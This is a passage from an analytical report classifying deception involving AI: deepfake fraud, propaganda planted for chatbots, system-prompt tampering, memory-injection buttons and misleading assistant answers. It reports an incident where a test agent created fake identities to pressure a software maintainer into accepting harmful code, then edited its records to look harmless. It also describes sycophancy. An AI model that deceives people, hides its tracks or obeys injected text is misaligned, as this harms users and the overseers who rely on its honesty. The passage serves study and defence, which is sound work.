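In both 2026 cases, the target heard from two seemingly independent people, an executive who made the request and a lawyer who confirmed it. The Arup worker saw what looked like several colleagues on screen. Careful employees look for a second opinion on an odd request, and the fraudsters supplied one. AI makes this easier because one group can imitate several known people. It isn't always necessary, though, as one of the accused allegedly played most of the British lawyers himself, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". According to ITPro's *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake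 fraud*, the script was meant to stop victims discussing the calls with other employees.

### Counts of AI misuse

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed early count. Researchers at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google collected media reports from January 2023 to March 2024 and ended up with 191 cases. Two researchers separately read each report and labelled its tactics, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. This makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two coders would agree without discussion.

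Several of the tactics resemble the military kinds of deception. "Impersonation" means assuming a real person's identity and acting on their behalf, so it is usually a ruse. "Falsification" means presenting fabricated events, places, objects or documents as real, so it is often a display.

| | Impersonation | Falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Times the label was used | 55 | 29 |
| To shape public opinion | 20 | 14 |
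| For scams and fraud | 22 | 1 |
| To make money from products or services | 2 | 9 |
| In audio or video | 49 of 56 | 6 of 34 |
| In images or text | 7 of 56 | 28 of 34 |

The lower rows have different totals because one use of a tactic can involve more than one medium. Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 55 of 249 labels (22%). Adding static images of real people and sexual images of real adults made without their consent raises the count to 97 labels (39%). People imitated voices and faces both to steal money and to influence opinion, but they hardly ever used fabricated scenes or documents for fraud.

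Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that these are counts of what journalists reported, and the press may be more likely to report a fake politician than a fake invoice. Their definition of misuse also covers only deliberate acts, so it leaves out false answers an assistant gives by mistake.

Newer figures cover different things. According to Help Net Security, the research firm Gartner found that 41% of corporate security chiefs had seen at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous 12 months, and 36% had seen one on a video call. IdentifAI, an Italian company that sells deepfake detection, says that private individuals were the target in 18.2% of the incidents it counted and business executives in 4%. But the target was unspecified or outside the main groups in 55.8% of the incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*,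 so the ranking of targets could easily change.

Police figures are much lower than survey figures. The Hong Kong Government recorded only three deepfake fraud cases from January to November 2024. One possible reason for the gap is that a company can mention a failed attempt in a survey without reporting it to the police. None of these sources can be combined with the 2024 study to measure growth.

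### Pictures of events that never happened

In 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled the stock market. Marchal and colleagues give it as an example of falsification, and they also mention AI-generated images that people shared in connection with the Israel-Hamas war. These are all straightforward displays. The Allies aimed their dummy tanks at German commanders, but an image on social media can reach anyone, and it isn't clear what the maker of the Pentagon image wanted people to do. A prankster, a hostile government or a trader betting on a fall in prices could have made it.

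The market reaction is in one way better evidence of harm than a view count, since people look at many things they don't believe. But it is weak evidence of how many people were fooled, because a trader who recognised the fake might still sell if he expected other traders to believe it.

A display can also change one detail of a real event. Someone altered photographs of Indian wrestlers whom police had detained during a protest, making the wrestlers appear to smile. Marchal and colleagues classify this as "appropriated likeness" because it uses the image of real people. But viewers who believed the pictures were wrong only about how the wrestlers looked in detention, not about who they were, which makes the pictures a display. Their categories depend mainly on what the content depicts and how someone uses it, while the military categories depend on how it misleads. Classifying a picture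 by the viewer's mistake is more useful for explaining how it misled someone.

Some clips belong in both military categories. In one, a fake Vladimir Putin declared martial law after Ukrainian forces had entered Russia. Viewers who believed it were wrong about both who was speaking and what the Russian government had done.

Others may belong in neither. The campaign arm of the Republicans in the US House of Representatives released an AI-generated advertisement that showed national parks turned into tent cities for migrants. Voters could find the pictures frightening while knowing that the tents did not exist. If so, the advertisement may have swayed them, but the pictures did not deceive them in the broad sense used here.

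### How well people recognise fakes

People identify deepfakes correctly only 55–60% of the time, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), while guessing would be right about 50% of the time on an equal mix of real and fake items. This range can't predict how well people will detect a particular fake, because a cloned voice on a bad phone line and a synthetic face in a sharp video contain different clues. People taking a test also usually know that some of the items are fake, whereas an employee on a work call normally assumes that the boss is real.

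Even the upper figure would be of little use at work, because most calls are genuine. Suppose an employee recognises 60% of fake calls but also mistakes 40% of genuine ones for fakes. If 10 out of 1,000 calls are fake, the employee will correctly suspect 6 of them and wrongly suspect 396 of the other 990. The chance that a suspicious-looking call is really fake is then

6 / (6 + 396) ≈ 1.5%

An employee who refused every request that looked suspicious would soon be in trouble with real managers for refusing genuine ones. The example is invented, and the result would improve if the employee were better at spotting fakes or if a larger share of the requests were fake. But it shows why telling staff to look more carefully is poor protection on its own.

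The Hong Kong police recommend checks that rely less on general impressions. They suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head, testing them with questions, and phoning to verify any request for money. A recording like the one in the Arup case would probably fail the first two tests, though software that imitates a person live may pass them. Calling a number the employee already has works no matter how realistic the video is. The alleged script in the American case seems designed to prevent this kind of check with someone outside the fraud.

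### Satire that loses its label

Four of the 55 impersonations in Marchal and colleagues' study were parodies. The study uses "impersonation" to mean imitating a real person, whether or not anyone is fooled.

Suppose a comedian posts a video of a fake prime minister announcing a tax on dogs, with the word "satire" in the caption. The comedian's followers laugh at it, but one of them sends the clip to a family group without the caption, and an aunt believes it. The comedian didn't try to deceive anyone. The follower may have assumed the joke was obvious, or may have dropped the caption on purpose. The aunt's mistake is the same in either case, and would be the same if a propagandist had produced the clip.

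The video alone therefore can't determine the category. Each act of sharing needs its own code, as the parts of Operation Bodyguard did. The comedian's post is not a ruse, but the forwarded message is a ruse if the follower removed the caption to fool the family. In that case, the missing caption is also an omission. If the follower forgot the caption, the message is misleading output with no deceiver, and the military list has no category for it. Putting the label inside the picture would make it harder to lose.

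Some serious uses of AI have the same weakness. In February 2024, two activist groups made recordings that urged Congress to act on gun violence, using synthetic voices of people killed in school shootings. Listeners who know the speakers are dead are not misled about who is talking, but without the introduction, someone could take the same recording for a real plea. The risk is greater in another case from the Google study, where TikTok users gave voices to missing children as well as dead ones, because a missing child might really have sent a message.

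### Genuine footage dismissed as AI-made

Convincing fakes also give people an excuse to reject real evidence, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". Marchal and colleagues say that prominent people can already dismiss unfavourable evidence as AI-generated, leaving others to prove that it is real, which is slow and expensive. They also worry that large amounts of cheap synthetic material will make people more sceptical of digital information in general.

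A politician who knows that a recording is authentic and calls it fake is telling an ordinary lie. Bell and Whaley would call this repackaging, because the politician presents something real as something else. The lie involves no AI-generated content, but it relies on the public knowing that such content exists.

The effect on the audience is harder to classify. Some people will wrongly believe that the recording is fake, which matches the M-type of military deception. Others will no longer know what to believe, which is the usual result of A-type deception. Definitions based on false beliefs fit this second case poorly, because a person who suspends judgement has lost a true belief without gaining a false one. Livingstone Smith's functional definition of lying fits better because it also covers depriving others of true information. It would be reasonable to count a deliberate attempt to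 create such doubt as deception, and to record separately whether the victim ended up wrong or unsure.

People can mistake real content for fake even when nobody is deceiving them. The imaginary employee above wrongly rejected 396 genuine calls this way. A viewer who sincerely believes that real footage of a bombing is fake makes the same mistake, and warnings about deepfakes may make it more common.

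### False identities that no person planned

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source software project. Although no AISI staff had asked it to deceive anyone, it created several fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who reviews changes, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

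The researchers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, most of which belonged to this one line of activity. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed. These conditions differ from ordinary use, so the results are very weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would do the same.

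The behaviour closely fits the definition of a ruse. The maintainer was supposed to believe that several independent people supported the change, when one agent controlled all the identities. As in the frauds against companies, the false identities backed each other up. The agent's purpose was also disguised, since the proposed change was meant to look like a normal contribution. But it is hard to say who the beneficiary was, because no thief stood to receive money and the testers who set the challenge did not want it solved this way.

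AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task and that nobody had instructed it to deceive. Strategic deception is therefore a reasonable label, because the fake identities could help only if the maintainer believed they were real. It is less certain whether the agent intended to deceive a real person, because AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting outside a fictional test. The traditional definition would count this as an attempt at most, because the maintainer did not give in.

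The Google researchers' scheme would exclude this case because it requires an individual or organisation to misuse AI deliberately. The military idea of a ruse needs a smaller change, which is to drop the assumption that a person planned the trick, as Gerwehr and Glenn did when they included the cuckoo's egg. As with a human impostor, the maintainer's protection was to examine the code rather than rely on the people who seemed to vouch for it. AISI is tightening limits on internet access in its own tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it is running.

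## Planted material and altered information channels

Military deceivers often give false material to a source that their target already trusts, such as a spy, a newspaper or a neutral diplomat, and the source passes it on. American doctrine calls such a source a conduit, though "information channel" is a plainer name. In Operation Mincemeat the channel was Spain, whose officials let German agents see the papers from the corpse. An AI assistant can be a channel too, since people ask it about the news and may never open the pages its answer is based on.

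### Agreement among sources

A false story is more convincing when several sources seem to confirm it. Before the Normandy landings, Juan Pujol, a double agent the British called Garbo, persuaded the Germans that he ran more than twenty informants in Britain. The informants did not exist, and their reports supported one another because Pujol and his British case officer had written them all.

Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds of being true, and any given website is three times as likely to publish it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent reports raise them to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if the second and third sites copied the first, they add no evidence, and the probability is still 75%. A reader who takes copies for independent reports will be far too confident, and software that favours claims found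 on many sites has the same weakness.

### How planted material reaches a user

One route is through training, because developers collect text from the web and can pick up planted articles. If many articles repeat a claim, the model may learn to give it a higher probability. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes an indirect version, in which Wikipedia contributors cited propaganda sites as sources. Because developers train models on Wikipedia, a model could then learn a propaganda claim from a much more respectable page. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news article, mentions research by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to influence a model of any size. This finding makes the route plausible, but a model trained on a false claim about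 a famous event also learns from all the accurate reports in the training data.

Web search is a faster route and leaves the model itself unchanged. The assistant's software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some pages and adds their text to the question. The model then uses the combined text to write its answer. Someone who wants to influence the answer needs a page that ranks well and closely matches what people ask. The British think tank Demos calls this "RAG poisoning", according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the term for answering from fetched documents.

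The documents can also be private. Ukraine's digital ministry warns that if a company connects an assistant to its own files, one fabricated file can change later answers, according to PSM7's *Росія отруює чатботи пропагандою*.

The last route is through the assistant's instructions. The company that runs the assistant (the operator) normally writes a "system prompt", which the software places before every conversation and users usually cannot see. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as to answer politely or discuss only the company's products, but anyone who can edit them can change what every user reads. Outsiders sometimes try to get a similar effect by putting text meant for the assistant, rather than human readers, on a web page. This works if the assistant treats text it should summarise as instructions to follow.

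### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant material for AI assistants is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified the network in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites look independent of each other, but they only copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

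The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has very few readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while the site of the Russian state broadcaster RT had about 14.4 million, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concludes that the articles are really meant for software. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

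Dougan's boast is evidence of an ambition in Russian propaganda circles, but a site with few readers may simply have failed to attract them. The American Sunlight Project, the non-profit that coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic, is more careful. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

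### Two audits of the same network

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of their answers. Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
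| Claims | 15 that the network had spread | 13: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 widely debunked, 5 very specific ones from Pravda stories |
| Wording | One third neutral, one third assuming the claim was true, one third trying to produce propaganda | All neutral yes-or-no questions |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

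The last row shows that the two groups found links to Pravda sites at fairly similar rates, so most of the gap in failures must come from how they asked questions and scored the answers.

The wording of a question probably matters a lot. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained why the Ukrainian president had blocked Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, and the app was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes it easier to answer no. Another third of NewsGuard's 450 prompts were written as if by a propagandist, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. There were 150 of these prompts, and NewsGuard counted about 151 failures across all its prompts. Some failures came from other prompts, as the Truth Social answers show, but the overall rate doesn't show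 how often chatbots would fail on an ordinary question.

Different scoring rules widen the gap. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim, even when the answer adds that nobody has verified it, whereas Alyukov and colleagues would count that answer only if it confirmed the claim. Neither rule is obviously right, because a reader may or may not notice the caution. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts.

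Another possible explanation is that, before the second test, companies corrected the answers mentioned in NewsGuard's widely publicized report. The Decoder, a German news site about AI, reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian platform VK. The change can't have been complete, because Copilot produced most of the Pravda links in the April test. But a count of only the links to the network's own sites will miss the VK posts.

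NewsGuard tested how easily chatbots repeat the network's claims when some users push them to, while Alyukov and colleagues tested what chatbots would tell a neutral user. Neither audit can measure how often people meet these claims in normal use, because both started from known falsehoods that most people never ask about.

### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues also disagree with NewsGuard about the cause. They blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search finds mainly unreliable ones. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But all 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's and 20 from prompts the researchers had written to match Pravda stories. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine,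 produced no Pravda links.

The study's results for Google's Gemini further weaken the case against the network. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the study's 21 failures, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. Those errors may have come from training data or other websites, or Gemini may have invented them. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same questions, but they did not test this.

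Still, the argument from narrow questions is weaker than it seems, because the pattern in the study fits both explanations. Even a skilful planter would struggle to outrank every major newspaper on whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine, so planted pages would get through mainly where they have little competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while the Pravda network translates everything it finds. They concede that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

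An invented event also creates its own data void, because no honest reporting on it exists. NewsGuard's analysts, writing in Lawfare, therefore treat voids and deliberate planting as parts of one problem. The same wrong answer can involve both, since planting is something people do and a void is a condition that lets false material through.

### Audits from 2026

The results from 2026 vary just as widely. In July, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. They left false narratives unchallenged less often than traditional search engines, whose first page sometimes contained nothing relevant except the false story. The AI summaries that appear above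 search results did worse than both. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context.

One of those chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, did worse in a smaller test. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), written for NewsGuard, reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to typical users, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. A result of 15% from 20 answers is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, though NewsGuard presents it as a sharp decline.

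The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which chose questions on topics it knew lacked reliable coverage. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. When repeating such claims, Mistral stated them as fact 48% of the time and Claude 28%. These results support the idea that data voids are dangerous, but they don't measure how reliable either model is on other subjects.

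An even larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's parliamentary election. It was written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Counting only sources that such states own directly, the shares fall to 17.8%, 6.6% and 1.4%, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). Neither the Pravda network nor data voids explain these citations.

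Only 44 of the 4,531 citations of such sources were to the Pravda network. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that most led to openly Russian institutions and media, such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the data-void explanation predicts the fewest citations. Citations also did not increase before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly attribute them to how assistants select sources.

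Wording mattered here too. When the Russian-language question was about discrimination against Russian speakers, 80% of answers cited at least one such source, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found the answers generally factual. If an answer takes an accurate election date from Sputnik, the reader is not deceived about the date but may not know who supplied it. In 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state media, the main text named the outlet only 42 times.

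Russia built most of the sites behind these answers years ago for human readers, and the assistants found them. The sites may well contain propaganda, but calling it "planted information" would imply that someone had aimed it at the assistants, which the study does not show.

### Changing the assistant's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with comments about the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions for the version of Grok that answers on X, and that the change violated its policies by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

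This account comes from the company whose controls failed, and the company has an interest in blaming a single rule-breaker. But if the account is broadly right, nobody had to create a false web page or wait for a search engine to find it. In military terms, this is like taking over the enemy's radio station instead of sending it a false news item. The method resembles a ruse, because users would mistake the words for Grok's normal answers.

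People noticed quickly because the subject appeared in Grok's replies in unrelated conversations. A change that affected only answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to spot, since each user would have seen one plausible, on-topic answer.

### Attempts to influence recommendations

Businesses also have reasons to influence what assistants recommend, and marketing firms now sell "generative engine optimisation", which adapts content so that AI systems use it more often. Demos warned about this trade in its July 2026 study, which tested five models on 50 narratives from a sanctioned Russian organisation. The models repeated or supported the organisation's claims in 16.6% of answers, and another 30.9% covered the topic without disclosing the sanctioned source. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, Demos researcher Carl Miller said the marketing firms were quickly developing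 skills that hostile groups could use, although the firms were not fighting an information war for any government. OpenAI replied that its tested model was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT.

Some companies have gone further than adapting their pages. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "summarise with AI" buttons that, when clicked, also sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found such attempts by about thirty companies. An assistant that stored the instruction might favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else. Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure is little guide to how many recommendations changed.

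A biased recommendation can mislead a user even if every sentence in it is true and the product is good. The user believes that the assistant recommended the product on its merits, when the company selling it had arranged the choice. A magazine that prints a paid article without saying so misleads its readers in the same way, but its publisher knows about the payment, while the assistant's developer may know no more than the user.

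### The assistant as target and messenger

One false story combined several kinds of deception. Someone made a video with the logo of the French magazine Le Point, claiming that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France were staying there illegally. The magazine had not reported this. Pro-Russian sites, including one in the Pravda network, spread the claim. Claude then repeated it in NewsGuard's test, citing the Pravda site. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed the claim to "a report by French magazine Le Point".

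The video was a ruse, because it passed as the work of a trusted magazine. Putting the story on websites where others would find it was planted information in Dunnigan and Nofi's sense. But neither label describes Meta AI's sentence, which gave the user the wrong source, one with a much better reputation than the site that had spread the story. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

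German officers who studied the Mincemeat papers at least knew that the papers had come from a corpse. Someone who gets planted material through an assistant may see only a fluent statement, which GDI describes as the model speaking "in its own voice". There may also be no links to check, because Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web in a way that produced no citations.

An assistant can reasonably be called a victim of deception only in a limited sense. Whether it has beliefs that could be false is disputed, but its answer can depend on a planted page, which researchers can test by removing the page and asking again. GDI ran a similar test by blocking 191 sites. Before the block, these sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 of Claude's answers, and afterwards for only one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions, 10 in one and 13 in the other.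 The sample is small, but it suggests that the claims also reached Claude from elsewhere. Blocking known propaganda sites may therefore remove them from an assistant's sources without correcting its answers.

Whoever planted the story can still be a deceiver under the traditional definition, since people can lie through an intermediary that has no intentions of its own. These audits give no evidence that the assistant repeats the story because a false belief would serve some objective, so "strategic deception" describes only what the planter did.

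"Planted information" therefore covers only the first half of such a case. The second half, how the assistant presented the claim, needs its own label. For example, GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia had not captured. Some answers did not repeat the claim. Others attributed it to the Russian defence ministry, either with a specific warning or without comment, or stated it as fact. Two coders could distinguish these answers using only the transcripts, but finding out who planted the story takes an investigation. The remedies also differ. A search company can lower a planted page's ranking, but only the assistant's developer can make it say that the army claiming the capture is the only source.

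## Fabrication, omission and misleading implication in what assistants say

An assistant attributed the claim about Volnoye to the Russian defence ministry without comment. Everything it said was true, but a reader could still conclude that the village had fallen. Military classifications barely distinguish such an answer from a false one, because they deal with whole operations. Philosophers and researchers who study conversation have classified deception in single remarks, and newer classifications made for AI borrow from their work.

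Three terms describe most misleading remarks. Fabrication, which other writers call falsification, means presenting false content as true. Omission, also called concealment, means leaving out what the recipient needs to avoid being misled. Misleading implication, also called equivocation or pragmatic distortion, means saying something true or vague that invites a false conclusion.

### Eight ways to deceive

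In 1977 the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, whose account of stating something was mentioned earlier, published a classification that combines two distinctions. A deceiver can cause an effect on someone's beliefs (commission) or let it happen (omission). The person can gain a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief, or never gain a true one. The table below illustrates the eight combinations with an assistant, a visitor and a museum that is closed on Mondays.

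| The visitor | Commission | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | The assistant says the museum opens on Mondays | The visitor misreads an old timetable aloud, and the assistant says nothing |
| Keeps a false belief | The visitor starts to doubt the old timetable, and the assistant confirms it | The visitor already plans to go on Monday, and the assistant doesn't correct the plan |
| Loses a true belief | The assistant talks the visitor out of believing that the museum is closed, leaving them unsure | The visitor is forgetting the closing day, and the assistant gives no reminder |
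| Never gains a true belief | The assistant deletes the closing day from a summary of the museum's website | The visitor has no idea about Mondays, and the assistant doesn't mention them |

Chisholm and Feehan also thought that people can deceive without intending to. Their definition of deceiving is the widest of the seven that Mahon considers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It clearly covers the answer about knuckle-cracking and arthritis, but it is too broad, because it counts letting someone remain without a true belief as deception. Mahon gives the example of a person who doesn't learn about an earthquake in a distant country. Under this definition, an assistant that gives the museum's opening hours without mentioning the earthquake has deceived the visitor.

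Mahon discusses the objection that deception requires a false belief, which would remove the last two rows of the table. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga has a false belief. The broad definition of deception used here also requires a false belief, but the last two rows are still useful for cases such as the viewer who no longer knows whether a genuine recording is real.

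The remaining omissions are hard to identify because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. The same is true of keeping someone in a false belief by commission, which requires that the person would have lost the belief, or been more likely to lose it, without the deceiver's act. In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) translated Chisholm and Feehan's categories into modal logic, a formal language that can express what an agent believes and brings about. They conclude that deception involves reasoning about causes, and that this reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, the assistant's silence seems to have kept the visitor in error until we learn that the visitor stopped reading before the end of the answer and would have missed a correction anyway.

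### What listeners expect

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how a true remark can communicate something it doesn't state. He argued that people in conversation follow an implicit rule, the cooperative principle, which they satisfy by meeting each other's expectations. *Deception, trust, and credibility*, an experimental study of negotiation, names four groups of expectations, which Grice called maxims. In the plain wording of *Information Manipulation Theory*, a page on the website Changing Minds, they come to this:

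- Quantity: the speaker gives all the information the listener would expect.
- Quality: the information is truthful and correct.
- Relation: it is relevant to the subject.
- Manner: the speaker puts it in a way that others can understand.

When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners usually assume that the speaker is still being cooperative. If it seems irrelevant, for example, they look for a chain of inferences that would make it relevant, as *Grice’s Cooperation Principle and Conversational Maxims* explains. Grice called this way of conveying more than the words mean "implicature".

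An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how someone can abuse a listener's assumption that a reply is relevant. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true. This doesn't answer the question, but John assumes it is meant to, so he infers that the illness kept them apart and that Mary hasn't seen him. In fact she had a date with Valentino the night before.

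The trick works only if John doesn't notice it. When Mark Antony tells the Romans that Brutus is an honourable man, he breaks the maxim of quality so openly that the crowd takes him to mean the opposite, and nobody is deceived about what he thinks.

In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack built a theory of deception on this difference. Under his Information Manipulation Theory, a speaker deceives by covertly and intentionally breaking one of the maxims. Later researchers who use the theory distinguish falsification, concealment and equivocation, which roughly match the maxims. Falsification breaks the maxim of quality, concealment breaks quantity, and equivocation usually breaks relation or manner. Mary's reply shows why the match is only rough, because it both sidesteps the question and leaves out the date.

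If language models have no intentions, nothing they produce can meet McCornack's definition. But a user who assumes that an assistant's sentence is relevant will infer the same implicature whether a person chose the sentence to mislead or a model produced it because similar sentences are common. Coders can therefore sort assistants' answers into falsification, concealment and equivocation without deciding whether the assistant intended anything.

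### Misleading people with the truth

Mary's reply is a palter, a truthful statement meant to mislead. Mahon gives several other examples. Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", in the present tense, hoping people would believe there had never been one. An academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." may want the staff to expect a wealthy physician.

A palter is not a lie under the traditional definition, because the speaker believes the statement. Some philosophers call it one anyway, because the speaker communicates something they believe to be false. In *The morality of deception*, Lycan finds no good argument that a flat lie is morally worse than misleading someone by implicature, all else being equal. He sees a large difference between either of these and merely not revealing something, although silence can sometimes deceive or be wrong for other reasons.

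*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on how people use and judge palters. Paltering was common in negotiations, and many negotiators preferred it to lying. They tended to defend themselves by saying that their statements were true, but the people they had misled cared about the false impression, and judged a palter especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question.

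Assistants mostly answer direct questions, so users may be just as unforgiving of a true but misleading answer. But the experiments studied people dealing with other people, and someone who thinks of an assistant as a tool may blame the developer or stop using it. "Palter" also implies a purpose, so "misleading implication" is the better term for assistants unless there is evidence that the wording was chosen to mislead.

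### Adding a purpose and a subject

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies misleading output from language models by the same three mechanisms. It also classifies the output by how far it serves a goal and by what it misrepresents.

Shi and colleagues place behavioural deception at one end of the goal dimension and strategic deception at the other. In behavioural deception, misleading output is a side effect of training. Their main example is hallucination, a false statement that a model produces as a plausible continuation of the text. Before calling deception strategic, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected the output for that reason.

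They take their definition of deception from Park and colleagues but drop the phrase about pursuing some outcome other than the truth, so deception becomes output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs. This removes Park and colleagues' awkward distinction between repeated misconceptions and confabulations, but it also makes "deception" cover ordinary errors, as long as they are systematic.

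The other new dimension is the object, which is what the recipient ends up wrong about. Five objects can occur with or without a goal. The examples below follow those of Shi and colleagues.

| Object | Fabrication | Omission | Misleading implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | An invented event | Missing context | A summary that selects evidence for one side |
| The model's certainty | False confidence | A gap in its knowledge that it doesn't mention | A caution too mild for the real doubt |
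| Its reasoning | An explanation made up afterwards | Missing steps | A valid-looking argument with a hidden gap |
| Its sources | An invented citation | No sign that it generated the text rather than looking it up | A real quotation used out of context |
| Its abilities | A claim to have used a tool it didn't use | An undisclosed limitation | "I can help with medical questions", from an unreliable system |

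The military list had no name for Meta AI's false attribution of a story to Le Point, which here counts as a fabrication about sources. Many answers in the Latvian election study drew on Russian state media without naming the outlet in the text, and these count as omissions about sources. Both labels describe what went wrong in the answer, regardless of who planted the original material.

Shi and colleagues reserve two further objects, future commitments and stated objectives, for strategic deception. CICERO's promise to defend England is a false commitment. But an assistant can also make a false promise without any strategy. For example, it might write "I'll remind you tomorrow morning" in an app that can't send reminders, just because helpful people often say such things. A coder could classify this as a false claim about the assistant's abilities, but the user who misses an appointment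 was relying on a promise. It would make more sense to allow commitments at both ends of the scale.

A separate label records the audience, which can be users, the evaluators who test a model, or the developers and processes that train it. The same model might be accurate with users but mislead evaluators, so a study of one audience is weak evidence about another.

### One supplement, three ways to mislead

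In an example from Shi and colleagues, an assistant tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." This statement could have any of three causes, and its wording does not show which. The model may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. This is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Or the model may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that a hopeful belief serves better.

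To illustrate the mechanisms, suppose researchers have run three trials of the supplement. A small one found that it reduced anxiety, and two larger ones found that it worked no better than a placebo.

The sentence about strong evidence is then a fabrication. A fact-checker can show this by comparing the sentence with the trials, without knowing anything about the user.

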